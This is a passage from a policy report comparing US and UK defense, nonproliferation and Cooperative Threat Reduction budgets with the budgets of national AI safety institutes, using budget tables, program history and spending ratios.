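|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research | 261 | 232 | 235 |
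| Advanced technology development | 230 | 241 | 310 |
| Later development, management and upgrades | 710 | 645 | 825 |
| **Total** | **1,201** | **1,118** | **1,370** |

The two organizations overlap in the early stages of research. DTRA took on the program's science and technology work when it was founded, and its research directorate still has a Chemical and Biological Technologies Department, which is named in a current call for proposals, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fundamental Research to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction (C-WMD)* (2024). In Pentagon budgets, "science and technology" normally means the first two rows of this table, or $473 million in FY2026. DTRA may manage most of that money, but it is part of the chemical and biological program's budget.

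DTRA's accounts suggest that it doesn't count the chemical and biological science funding as its own. They show $676 million in research costs for FY2025, close to its own research budget of $638 million. With that funding included, research costs would probably be closer to $1.1 billion.

The two budgets can therefore be added together, for a total of $2,736 million in FY2026, including CTR. But adding the chemical and biological program to a list of every contract that DTRA manages could count up to $473 million twice.

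The program's full cost is higher because it also buys equipment. HigherGov's *Chemical Biological Situational Awareness* lists a $215 million request for detection and identification equipment alone in FY2025. If the program spent the same amount on this equipment in FY2026, its total cost that year would be at least $1.3 billion.

Britain's National AI Biosecurity Initiative has some of the same aims. If spread evenly over three years, its £165 million would come to about $73 million a year, one-fifteenth of the American program's research budget. But the American program also covers chemical weapons, and it mainly protects soldiers, while the British money is meant to protect the public.

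### Prevention and war-fighting

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official purpose includes both preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction and winning a war against a country that has them. The agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) lists five core functions, only one of which is mainly about preventing and reducing threats. The others include supporting America's nuclear deterrent and developing technology for troops. The agency's main focus is China's weapons.

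DTRA's work on deeply buried targets clearly supports war-fighting. An enemy can hide a weapons factory or a command post under a mountain, where an ordinary bomb can't reach it. DTRA's engineers study such sites, test weapons against them and update the software that planners use to predict the damage. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, called DTRA "the world's leading expert on deeply buried underground targets".

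This report counts destroying a hidden weapons factory as war-fighting. Destroying one could also prevent an attack, but it takes military force, and AI safety budgets include nothing comparable. The table sorts each line of the FY2026 budget by its main use.

| Budget line | $ million | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | 283 | Prevention |
| Operations | 684 | Mixed |
| Cyber operations | 69 | Finding and fixing weaknesses |
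| Research on protecting critical missions | 24 | Finding and fixing weaknesses |
| Systems development, including treaty verification | 15 | Mixed |
| Basic and applied research | 165 | Mixed |
| Advanced technology development | 374 | Mostly war-fighting |
| Software for tracking threats | 4 | Mostly war-fighting |

The mixed budget lines are hard to divide because the same science often serves both purposes. DTRA requested $161 million for applied research in FY2026, including $99 million for nuclear technology. Some of the nuclear technology money pays for finding nuclear material and tracing the source of a nuclear explosion, which could help deter an attack. The same project studies how to keep military equipment working after a nuclear blast.

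DTRA's stations for detecting nuclear tests are a clearer case of prevention. The agency operates 32 of them as part of a worldwide network. Some record vibrations in the ground or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. In return for its data, the United States gets access to 274 other stations and laboratories. An explosion is easier to locate and identify with measurements from several places, especially if some are close to it.

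In FY2025 the seismic and sound stations supplied usable data 99% of the time, against a target of 98%. The stations that detect radioactive material did so 98% of the time, against a target of 95%.

The budget tables don't show what it costs to run the network's 32 stations. HigherGov's *Other Major Equipment* lists an $8.8 million request for FY2025 that covers station upgrades along with other equipment. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency requested $7.5 million in FY2020 for related research. Neither figure includes routine operations.

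### Red teams and AI testing

DTRA's "mission assurance" assessments are the closest parallel to AI model testing. DTRA uses them to look for weaknesses that could stop the military from carrying out an important task. For instance, a radar site might depend on a single power line or on a control system that an attacker could enter from the internet.

Pentagon leaders decide which missions matter most, and DTRA works out what those missions depend on. A "blue" team examines equipment, software and procedures for known vulnerabilities, while a "red" team imitates an enemy and tries to disrupt the mission. DTRA then reports the weaknesses and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Senior officials decide whether to fix a weakness, limit the damage it could do or accept the risk.

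AISI and CAISI test models by trying to get them to help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Like DTRA's testers, their staff look for failures before an attacker finds them and leave the repairs to someone else. But DTRA tests its own department's systems, so unlike AISI it doesn't depend on a private company's permission. AI models also change faster than the systems DTRA tests, since a company can replace a model within months.

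The cyber operations account, $69 million in FY2026, is the best available indication of what the assessments cost. It is almost seven times CAISI's ceiling and not far below AISI's budget of about $80 million. The cyber assessments probably cost less than this, since the account may also pay to protect DTRA's own networks. But the $69 million excludes physical assessments, such as checks on buildings and power supplies, which the main operating account probably covers.

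Research adds $24 million, including $15 million for analyzing risks to critical infrastructure. HigherGov's *Management, Technical & International Support* describes this program as a key part of mission assurance. The rest is for software that tracks such risks across the department. The FY2027 request includes no money for either line, though the Pentagon may have moved the work to another account.

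The financial report lists "complex cyber assessments" among DTRA's achievements but doesn't give their number, so the cost of one assessment can't be calculated and compared with the cost of CAISI's reports on frontier models.

### How much resembles AI safety work

A low estimate includes only three budget lines: cyber operations, research on protecting critical missions, and the systems development line that includes verification technology. These total $108 million, or 7% of DTRA's FY2026 budget. Some of this money has other uses, such as computer models of weapons effects, but the estimate also omits physical assessments, treaty inspections and the running costs of the monitoring stations, all of which probably come out of the operating account.

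If those activities take up a quarter of the operating account, the total rises to $279 million, or 17% of the budget. That share is an assumption, because the Pentagon's table lists operations as a single sum. Each additional tenth of the operating account would add $68 million.

These activities resemble AI safety spending under the narrow definition. The world's AI safety institutes spend about $120 million a year in total. DTRA spends nearly that much on comparable work on the low estimate, and more than twice as much on the high estimate. CTR is more like the public defenses in the broad definition, and including it would raise the high estimate to $562 million, about a third of DTRA's budget.

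## Cooperative Threat Reduction and nuclear nonproliferation

CTR, which accounts for $283 million of DTRA's FY2026 budget, began as an emergency measure. In August 1991 a coup attempt by Soviet officials failed in Moscow, and the Soviet Union soon broke up. Its nuclear weapons were at hundreds of sites in what became Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. NNSA's nonproliferation account, which is more than eight times as large as CTR, grew partly out of the same emergency.

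### The Nunn-Lugar law

In November 1991, three months after the failed Soviet coup, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successor states destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, move and store them safely, and keep them from spreading. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed the measure as an amendment to a bill on a European arms treaty, and the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8. The law added nothing to the defense budget, so the Pentagon had to take the money from its other programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

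Supporters feared that someone would steal, sell or use a Soviet weapon while nobody was firmly in control. Nunn told the Senate that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest spread of them. Opponents called the measure foreign aid and argued that American help would free Moscow's money for new weapons. Members of Congress repeated both objections for years.

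Cooperative Threat Reduction spending started slowly. By June 1994, two and a half years after the law passed, the Pentagon had committed $223 million of the program's $969 million and paid out about $50 million, or 5% of the total, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

Spending on Cooperative Threat Reduction was slow at first because of policy and diplomatic delays, not a lack of money. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy first had to agree on policy. The United States then had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" with each country, covering customs rules and the legal protection of American staff, before it could spend anything there. Russian secrecy about nuclear and chemical weapons made the talks harder. Spending rose sharply only in the mid-1990s, after the Clinton administration had given the program more political support and set up a commission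 with Russia to choose projects.

### CTR's annual budgets

The table shows CTR's budget in nominal dollars and in 2025 dollars. The inflation-adjusted figures are based on the US consumer price index and are approximate, rounded to the nearest $10 million.

| Fiscal year | $ million | 2025 $ million | Fiscal year | $ million | 2025 $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 400 | 920 | 2005 | 409 | 670 |
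| 1993 | 400 | 890 | 2006 | 416 | 660 |
| 1994 | 400 | 870 | 2007 | 372 | 580 |
| 1995 | 400 | 850 | 2008 | 428 | 640 |
| 1996 | 300 | 620 | 2009 | 434 | 650 |
| 1997 | 365 | 730 | 2010 | 424 | 630 |
| 1998 | 382 | 760 | 2011 | 523 | 750 |
| 1999 | 440 | 850 | 2012 | 508 | 710 |
| 2000 | 476 | 890 | 2014 | 581 | 790 |
| 2001 | 443 | 810 | 2015 | 365 | 500 |
| 2002 | 403 | 720 | 2016 | 358 | 480 |
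| 2003 | 417 | 730 | 2025 | 296 | 300 |
| 2004 | 451 | 770 | 2026 | 283 | 280 |

The figures through FY2012 and for FY2016 are amounts Congress authorized. Those for FY2014 and FY2025 are actual figures, and those for FY2015 and FY2026 are enacted. The table leaves out FY2013 and FY2017 to FY2024.

CTR's budget was fairly steady in nominal dollars until 2014, but adjusted for inflation it has undergone a long decline. Congress authorized $8.8 billion from FY1992 to FY2012, which is about $15.7 billion in 2025 prices, or an average of $750 million a year. The FY2026 budget is 38% of that average and less than a third of the FY1992 figure in the same prices.

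Part of the decline in CTR funding reflects work that moved to other departments' budgets. In FY1996 the new Republican majority in the House tried to cut CTR to $200 million and settled with the Senate on $300 million. But total American spending on threat reduction in Russia rose that year, because the Department of Energy received $70 million to protect nuclear material and the State Department took on a center in Moscow that gave research grants to former weapons scientists.

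By FY2013 the United States was spending about $1.65 billion a year on threat-reduction and nonproliferation programs across several departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Cooperative Threat Reduction accounted for less than a third of that total.

A single project could also take up much of the budget. In FY2004, a plant for destroying chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye in Russia accounted for $200 million, almost 45% of CTR's request. The House had distrusted the project for years, and Congress had refused to fund its construction in FY2000 and FY2001.

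The biggest drop in the table came after June 2013, when Russia let its umbrella agreement with the United States expire. Russia could by then afford to do the work itself, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors at sensitive military sites. CTR's budget fell by 37% in one year, from $581 million to $365 million, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). The end of missile and chemical weapons projects in Russia explains much of the drop, and the completion of a border surveillance system in Jordan explains about a third.

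### What CTR destroyed

DTRA kept a public scorecard of the program's results. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reproduces the final version, from 31 May 2013:

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Result by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
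| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76% |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 55% |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | 93% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 | 100% |

The program had also sealed all 194 listed nuclear test tunnels and holes, improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and paid to transport 616 trainloads of warheads. It had destroyed 4,128 metric tons of chemical agent, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). That was 75% of CTR's target but only about 10% of the original stock of 39,986 tons.

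The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says that CTR destroyed 2,531 missiles and so deactivated "up to" 7,616 warheads. The agency therefore seems to have calculated the warhead figure from the missiles destroyed rather than by counting warheads. Deactivating a warhead also does not destroy it. CTR paid for trains to carry deactivated warheads to storage or to plants that could dismantle them.

Three of the four countries gave up their nuclear weapons. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Kazakhstan became free of them in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. This is probably the program's most important result, because it left one nuclear state where there could have been four.

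### How much of this CTR caused

The scorecard shows what CTR paid for, some of which might have happened without it. The three countries had already promised in 1992 to send all their warheads to Russia. Kazakhstan finished sending its warheads less than a year after GAO found that CTR had paid out only $50 million across the whole region, which can't have covered much of the physical work by then. The promise of more money may still have helped persuade the three governments, but a count of missiles can't show whether it did.

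Arms control treaties also required some of the cuts that CTR funded in Russia. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) obliged both sides to eliminate missiles, launchers and bombers, and CTR helped the former Soviet states meet its terms. American money mattered most in the 1990s, when Russia's economy was extremely weak and newspapers reported that Russian nuclear material was turning up on the black market in Western Europe. By 2012, Russia could pay for the work itself, so the case that destroying the weapons depended on CTR was much weaker.

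GAO reported in 1994 that the program's chances of meeting its objectives "varied widely". In a follow-up a year later, GAO recalled that, at the time of the first report, the Pentagon had not estimated the program's total cost or begun to audit how recipients used the aid. Congress then required a total cost estimate, a multiyear plan and a report on how the Pentagon would check that recipients used the aid properly. In 1996, GAO again reported that the likely effects varied greatly from project to project.

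Threat-reduction projects could stall even after the Pentagon had bought the equipment, as happened at Russian warhead storage sites. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing, which Russia's defense ministry promised to install, but the ministry reportedly made little progress. The Pentagon also bought and tested alarms and other equipment that it could not install because Russia would not let Americans inside the sites. The two governments did not agree on limited access until February 2003, more than eleven years after the Nunn-Lugar law passed.

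CTR had more success helping Russia move warheads. It supplied better railcars, vehicles for responding to accidents, and armored blankets to shield warheads from attack in transit. The blankets cost only $3.1 million. With this help, Russia moved 1,000 to 1,500 warheads a year. CTR's contribution is easier to see here because the equipment was new and Russia used it, but no one knows how many thefts or accidents it prevented.

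Some of the most favorable accounts of CTR come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the program. Harahan wrote *With Courage and Persistence*, a history the agency published, to celebrate the public servants behind CTR's success. The cautious reading is that political decisions in Moscow, Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty made disarmament possible, and that CTR made it faster and safer than it would have been.

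### The cut proposed for FY2027

Congress enacted $282.8 million for CTR in FY2026, and the administration requested $221.3 million for FY2027, a cut of 22%. The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) explains the cut as an effort to bring the department's programs into line with the priorities of the 2026 defense strategy and to have allies and partners carry more of the burden.

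Neither reason has much to do with weapons of mass destruction. The department uses nearly the same sentence to explain cuts to disaster relief and to the training of forces that fight the Islamic State. It doesn't argue that the threat has shrunk or that CTR has finished a large project, as it could have argued after the work in Russia ended.

The cut to CTR is somewhat deeper than the 17% cut to the department's overall security cooperation budget. Within that budget, money for training with foreign forces would rise 49%, with more exercises in the Indo-Pacific.

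CTR now works on biological, chemical and nuclear threats around the world. The department doesn't divide the $221.3 million among them, so it is unclear which work would lose most. Burden sharing may be harder for threat reduction than for ordinary defense, because a rich ally can buy its own tanks, but a poor country with an insecure laboratory may not have the money to secure it. If the laboratory stays insecure, the danger to Americans remains.

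### NNSA's nonproliferation account

NNSA requested $2.39 billion for its Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account in FY2027, 1% more than Congress enacted for FY2026. Despite the small overall increase, the request makes large changes within the account, which the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists line by line.

| Part of the account ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
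|---|---|---|---|
| Removing and disposing of weapons-usable material | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Securing material and stopping smuggling | 525 | 391 | −26% |
| Export controls, inspections and treaty verification | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Research and development | 809 | 819 | +1% |
| Construction | 10 | 0 | −100% |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531 | 686 | +29% |
| Pensions, less money left over from earlier years | −48 | 14 | – |
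| **Total** | **2,367** | **2,390** | **+1%** |

#### Removing and securing material

Many research reactors and factories for medical isotopes once ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb. NNSA helps their owners switch to less enriched fuel and removes the dangerous material. It has converted 111 such facilities or confirmed that they have shut down. It has also removed, or confirmed the disposal of, 7,347 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for several hundred nuclear weapons, according to NNSA's head in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026).

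The FY2027 target is to remove only 15 kilograms of material from partner countries. Much of the material that was easy to reach has probably already been removed. NNSA also plans to turn uranium into as much as 1.5 metric tons of fuel material for new American reactors in FY2027, so part of the account now supports the nuclear industry as well as nonproliferation.

The next part of the account protects material in place. Its largest line, $258 million in FY2026, deals with radioactive sources that couldn't produce a nuclear explosion but could contaminate a city. For example, some hospitals irradiate donated blood with machines that contain radioactive cesium, which an attacker could spread with ordinary explosives. Congress wants these machines out of the United States by the end of 2027, and NNSA has removed or signed contracts to remove 94% of them. The office also helps other countries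 use American detectors to catch smugglers.

NNSA explains the cut to this work mainly by noting that Congress gave it more than it requested for FY2026. Some of the extra money will last into FY2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. House appropriators want to go further and reduce the whole account to $2.08 billion, with the stated aim of making foreign countries less dependent on the United States over the long term.

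#### Detection, inspection and response

Research and development is the largest part of the account. It includes $309 million in FY2026 for detecting nuclear explosions, more than CTR's entire budget. NNSA builds sensors, carried on GPS satellites, that detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and it delivered two sets in 2025. Another $300 million goes to research on detecting secret weapons programs, for instance by finding signs that a country is enriching uranium.

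A smaller office supports international inspectors and each year provides about 10,000 technical reviews of applications to export sensitive goods. It also develops ways to verify arms control treaties.

The counterterrorism program runs teams of scientists who can find, identify and disable a nuclear device. The teams carried out 80 unclassified emergency operations in 2025, and they help guard events such as the Super Bowl. The FY2027 request would shift money from keeping material out of terrorists' hands to dealing with a device once they have one. It would add $154 million for this program and cut a combined $197 million from removing and securing material.

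The counterterrorism program also plans to have nuclear experts evaluate frontier AI models for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons, including at classified levels. This work fits the narrow definition of AI safety spending. NNSA doesn't give a budget for it, but 2% of the $651 million requested for counterterrorism and counterproliferation would be $13 million, more than CAISI's ceiling.

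#### Nonproliferation and warheads

NNSA requested $27.44 billion for warheads, in a separate account, which is 35% more than the regular FY2026 appropriation. Much of the increase replaces one-time money from the 2025 reconciliation law. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the FY2026 figure at $24.2 billion with that money included, so the increase over that total is about 13%.

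Projects and facilities can move between NNSA's nonproliferation and weapons accounts. In May 2025 President Trump halted most of a program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium from American weapons. NNSA is ending a construction project for that program in South Carolina and sending its equipment to a plant that will make plutonium cores for new warheads. It is also transferring a plutonium facility at Los Alamos to the warhead program. That transfer explains most of the $68 million fall in the nonproliferation account's plutonium line. The lower nonproliferation budget therefore partly reflects a change in how the government wants to use the same material and equipment.

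### Why the account is larger than CTR

In FY2026 the nonproliferation account was 8.4 times the size of CTR. One reason is a division of labor that began in the 1990s, when the work of securing nuclear material abroad moved from CTR's budget to the Department of Energy, which had the laboratories and nuclear expertise. Congress appropriated about $6.4 billion for that work alone between FY1993 and FY2014.

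The NNSA account also pays for work that CTR never did, such as satellite sensors, emergency teams and export reviews. Most of this work has to continue indefinitely, because satellites wear out and response teams have to keep training, whereas a missile has to be destroyed only once. CTR could shrink when its work in Russia stopped, but NNSA needs most of its detection and response budget every year, even in years without an incident.

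The two parts of the account that remove and secure dangerous material are more comparable to CTR. They had $853 million in FY2026, three times as much as CTR. Some of that money pays for work inside the United States, so the gap in foreign assistance is even smaller.

Funding for CTR and these two parts, the work that most resembles the original Nunn-Lugar program, would fall 23%, from $1,136 million in FY2026 to $878 million in FY2027, while the nonproliferation account as a whole grew slightly. Money left over from FY2026 and the plutonium transfer explain some of the fall.

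### The parallel with AI safety spending

Of the older programs, Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is the closest in purpose to AI safety spending. Congress created it within months of noticing a new danger, and it paid for prevention rather than fighting. William Perry, a former defense secretary, called it "defense by other means". It has also remained small compared with the forces it was meant to make less necessary. The $221 million requested for CTR in FY2027 is less than 1% of the request for warheads.

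Both kinds of program also depend on the consent of outside governments or companies. CTR could work only where a government let it in. It had no good way of dealing with Syria's chemical weapons until the Syrian government agreed in 2013 to give them up. AISI likewise needs AI companies' consent to test models before release. Funding doesn't guarantee such access. The Pentagon had the money and equipment for its work at Russian warhead stores years before it could get into them.

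CTR's early years also suggest that a new safety program may struggle to spend a sudden increase in funding. The Pentagon had paid out 5% of CTR's money by mid-1994. NIST left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025. But CTR later managed budgets of more than $400 million, so its slow early spending was a poor predictor of how much it could eventually use.

Unlike AI safety programs, CTR began with a list of what there was to destroy. Of 48 known missile submarines, it planned to destroy 40 and had destroyed 33 by 2013. As a crude unit cost, CTR's authorized budgets from FY1992 to FY2012 come to about $2 million per deactivated warhead in 2025 prices, although the money also paid for work on chemical and biological weapons.

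There is no list of dangerous AI systems to eliminate, as there was for weapons under Cooperative Threat Reduction. Testers often don't know what a model can do before testing it, and its developer may replace it a few months later. Anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, and deleting one copy leaves the others untouched. Cutting up a missile submarine, by contrast, reduces the threat because the submarine is expensive to replace and hard to hide. AI safety work has no comparable point of completion, so it is difficult to work out how much money would be enough.

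CTR paid for work that Russia and its neighbors couldn't afford in the 1990s, but the leading AI companies can afford to test their own models, and two of them have offered Britain up to £200 million in credits. Public money is useful in AI mainly because it pays for independent testers and for research that the companies neglect. A program modeled closely on CTR would instead pay the companies to make their own products safe, which would be hard to justify.

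CTR's later work is a closer match to AI safety work than its destruction of missiles. By FY2016, biological projects made up nearly 60% of its budget request. A laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample, and a scientist who knows how to turn it into a weapon can't unlearn it. DTRA had secured 47 of a planned 82 laboratories by May 2013, but this count doesn't measure how much less likely a theft or an accident had become. AISI's count of more than 30 tested models doesn't measure a reduction in risk either.

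## How large the gap is and what it depends on

CTR's FY2026 budget is 28 times CAISI's but only 3.5 times AISI's, so the gap between defense and AI safety spending depends on which budgets are compared. The table divides American budgets by CAISI's $10 million ceiling, by AISI's £60 million (about $80 million) and by the $120 million a year that national AI safety institutes spend under the narrow definition. Every row except the last uses enacted FY2026 budgets.

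| American program | $ million | Multiple of CAISI | Multiple of AISI | Multiple of all institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 4,322 | 432 | 54 | 36 |
| Nuclear nonproliferation (NNSA) | 2,367 | 237 | 30 | 20 |
| DTRA, including CTR | 1,618 | 162 | 20 | 13 |
| Chemical and biological defense research | 1,118 | 112 | 14 | 9.3 |
| CTR | 283 | 28 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| CTR, FY2027 request | 221 | 22 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

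Congress enacted $282.8 million for CTR in FY2026, about 28 times CAISI's $10 million. For FY2027 the administration requested $221.3 million for CTR, 2.8 times AISI's planned £60 million ($79.8 million at £1 = $1.33). If the pound were worth 10% less, the ratio would be 3.1.

Only four of the 18 ratios reach 100, the minimum for "orders of magnitude" in the plural, and all four have CAISI's budget as the denominator. Nine more are between 10 and 100, and five are below 10.

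Some threat-reduction programs are even smaller than CAISI. The Department of War lists $6.7 million in FY2026, two-thirds of CAISI's ceiling, for its International Counter-Proliferation Program, which helps other countries stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

CAISI's budget is only part of what the United States spends on AI safety. Adding NSF's grants and a tenth of DARPA's proposed AI research (the share is a guess) brings the total to $38 million. The nonproliferation account is 62 times as large as that total, and CTR is about seven times as large.

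Comparing American defense budgets with AISI's means comparing countries of very different sizes. When the Center for AI Policy compared the institutes' budgets with one another in 2024, it noted a similar problem: the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, so equal budgets would not mean equal effort.

The last column understates the gap, whereas the CAISI column overstates it, because the last column compares one country's defense programs with the AI budgets of five countries and the EU. A fairer comparison would also count what the other governments spend on nonproliferation.

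### The FY2027 requests and the broad definition

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in FY2027. If Congress granted all the FY2027 requests, the ratio of every American program's budget to CAISI's would fall by more than half. The table also compares the requests with the $334 million a year that governments would spend under the broad definition in 2027/28.

| American program | FY2027 request ($ million) | Multiple of CAISI's request | Multiple of the broad world total |
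|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 5,039 | 187 | 15 |
| Nuclear nonproliferation (NNSA) | 2,390 | 89 | 7.2 |
| DTRA, including CTR | 1,642 | 61 | 4.9 |
| Chemical and biological defense research | 1,370 | 51 | 4.1 |
| CTR | 221 | 8.2 | 0.7 |

On these figures, only DARPA would still have more than 100 times as much money as CAISI. But Congress may not agree to them. House appropriators favor up to $15 million for CAISI and $2.08 billion for nonproliferation, a ratio of 139. Until a full-year bill passes, the FY2026 ratio of 237 is probably closer to the actual ratio between the two programs' funding.

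The broad definition makes a bigger difference. Under it, governments would spend about 50% more on AI safety than the administration wants for CTR. Britain's share alone, $282 million, is almost exactly CTR's FY2026 budget. The nonproliferation account would be about seven times the broad world total if Britain spent its October 2026 package over three years, 5.5 times if over two years, and 8.4 times if over four.

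Almost all of this change comes from Britain. CAISI's $10 million is the whole American entry under both definitions, so the gap within the United States is the same under either. The broad definition also includes AI regulators, while none of the American budgets in the table includes the civilian nuclear regulator. Counting regulators on both sides would widen the gap again.

AISI's budget increase affects the gap less. If the extra £120 million is spread over three years and added to the £60 million a year that DSIT planned, AISI will have about £100 million ($133 million) a year. CTR's FY2027 request is 1.7 times that amount, and the nonproliferation request is 18 times that amount.

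### CTR's first years

CTR's early budgets may be a better comparison than its current one for institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. Congress authorized $400 million a year for CTR from FY1992 to FY1995, an average of about $880 million a year in 2025 prices. That is 88 times CAISI's ceiling, 11 times AISI's budget and seven times the total for all institutes. These gaps are about three times as wide as those with CTR's FY2026 budget.

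Comparing payments gives nearly the opposite result. The Pentagon had paid out about $50 million by June 1994, which comes to roughly $45 million a year in 2025 prices. That is four or five times CAISI's ceiling but little more than half of AISI's budget.

The authorizations measure how much Congress was willing to commit to a new danger, and no government has yet made a commitment of that size to AI safety. The payments are a better guide to how much work the money bought at first. AISI's budget covers one year's operations, so the payments are probably the fairer comparison.

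### British AI safety and British defense

Comparing AISI with other British programs removes the difference in country size. The Ministry of Defence's net spending on research and development was £3.1 billion in 2024/25 (*MOD departmental resources*, 2026), 52 times AISI's planned budget. Research alone accounted for £2.1 billion of that, or 35 times AISI's budget. The ministry's spending on research and development rose by £426 million in a single year, an increase seven times the size of AISI's budget.

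The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's main research agency, reported income of £971 million for 2024/25, 16 times AISI's budget (Dstl, 2025). Most of that came from the ministry, so adding it to the ministry's £3.1 billion would count much of the money twice.

A newer body, UK Defence Innovation, looks for commercial technology that the armed forces can adopt quickly. It has a protected budget of at least £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *A new era for defence innovation*. That is nearly seven times AISI's budget. The UK government announced that UK Defence Innovation planned to spend more than £142 million on drones and anti-drone weapons in its first year.

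Britain's spending on nuclear threat reduction abroad is far lower. UKNNL, the government's nuclear laboratory, won a £10.5 million contract in August 2026 for three and a half years of work on safeguards, the inspections and accounting that help detect the diversion of nuclear material into weapons (UKNNL, 2026). The UK government reported giving more than £10 million since 2020 to the Nuclear Security Fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and spending £12 million on securing nuclear material in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. An older program, Global Threat Reduction, spent £20.8 million in 20 countries between the 2014 and 2016 nuclear security summits, according to the UK government's *National Progress Report*.

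| British spending | £ million a year | Period | Multiple of AISI's £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence research and development | 3,100 | 2024/25 | 52 |
| Dstl | 971 | 2024/25 | 16 |
| UK Defence Innovation | at least 400 | Annual budget | 6.7 |
| Global Threat Reduction | about 10 | 2014–2016 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear security in Ukraine | about 4 | 2022 to early 2025 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear safeguards contract | 3 | From 2026 | 0.05 |
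| IAEA Nuclear Security Fund | about 2 | 2020 to early 2025 | 0.03 |

The three most recent nuclear items come to about £9 million a year. The true total is slightly lower because some of the help for Ukraine went through the IAEA fund and is counted twice. AISI gets between six and seven times as much, so the usual gap is reversed for this kind of work.

This list of British programs is incomplete. The foreign ministry runs Britain's only cross-government fund dedicated to countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to FCDO's *Counter Proliferation Programme guidance*, but its notice to applicants doesn't give the fund's size. Britain also has a Global Nuclear Security Programme, which helps other countries protect civilian nuclear sites. Together, these two and any smaller programs would have to cost more than £50 million a year for the total to match AISI's budget.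 Dstl's chemical and biological defense work at Porton Down would add more, but it is closer to the Pentagon's chemical and biological program than to CTR.

Britain gives only about £2 million a year to the IAEA's fund but is its second-largest national contributor. Most countries therefore spend little on threat reduction abroad, and the American programs are unusually large. Britain may spend little partly because the United States spends so much. The United States may likewise benefit from AISI's tests of American models.

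### Hardware and destruction work

A nonproliferation program has to pay for trucks, detectors, secure buildings and the removal of uranium. An AI testing center mainly needs skilled staff and computing power. Governments could therefore make a similar effort on both and still spend much more on nonproliferation.

To test this objection, the next table leaves out the parts of the defense budgets that pay for equipment and operations. It includes only earlier-stage research at DARPA and the chemical and biological program, NNSA's nonproliferation research, and the DTRA work that most resembles AI testing.

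| Part of the FY2026 budget | $ million | Multiple of CAISI | Multiple of AISI | Multiple of all institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic and applied research | 2,083 | 208 | 26 | 17 |
| NNSA, nonproliferation research and development | 809 | 81 | 10 | 6.7 |
| DTRA, comparable work, high estimate | 279 | 28 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Chemical and biological defense, basic and applied research | 232 | 23 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
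| DTRA, comparable work, low estimate | 108 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Counting only comparable work shrinks the gap by about half for DARPA and by two-thirds for nonproliferation. The gap shrinks most for DTRA, where such work makes up between a fifteenth and a sixth of the budget. Even the NNSA research budget includes hardware, such as satellite sensors. Excluding its $309 million for detecting nuclear explosions leaves $500 million, which is 50 times CAISI's ceiling and six times AISI's budget.

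The objection is weaker against defense laboratories, which also spend much of their money on people. Dstl spent £374 million on its own staff in 2024/25, six times AISI's entire budget, and £416 million on outside work and purchases. It has more than 5,000 staff, while AISI has just over 100 technical staff. By headcount the gap could be as wide as 50 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 in money. If AISI has another 100 employees in other jobs, the headcount gap is still 25 to 1.

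AI testing isn't especially cheap per person either. Dstl delivers about £189,000 of research a year for each full-time employee. AISI's budget comes to as much as £600,000 for each member of its technical staff, although it also covers other employees, computing and grants.

In the United States, the gap is smaller when measured by staff than by budget. DTRA's research directorate has 392 staff, about 22 times as many as CAISI's perhaps 18, while DTRA's research budget is 58 times CAISI's.

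Differences in what the money buys therefore explain a good part of the American gap, often a factor of two or three and sometimes more. They don't explain why CAISI has about a hundredth as much money as NNSA's nonproliferation research, which also relies heavily on scientists and computers. AI safety may also need more hardware in the future. House appropriators, for example, want NIST to pay for research on more secure AI chips.

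### Money from companies and foundations

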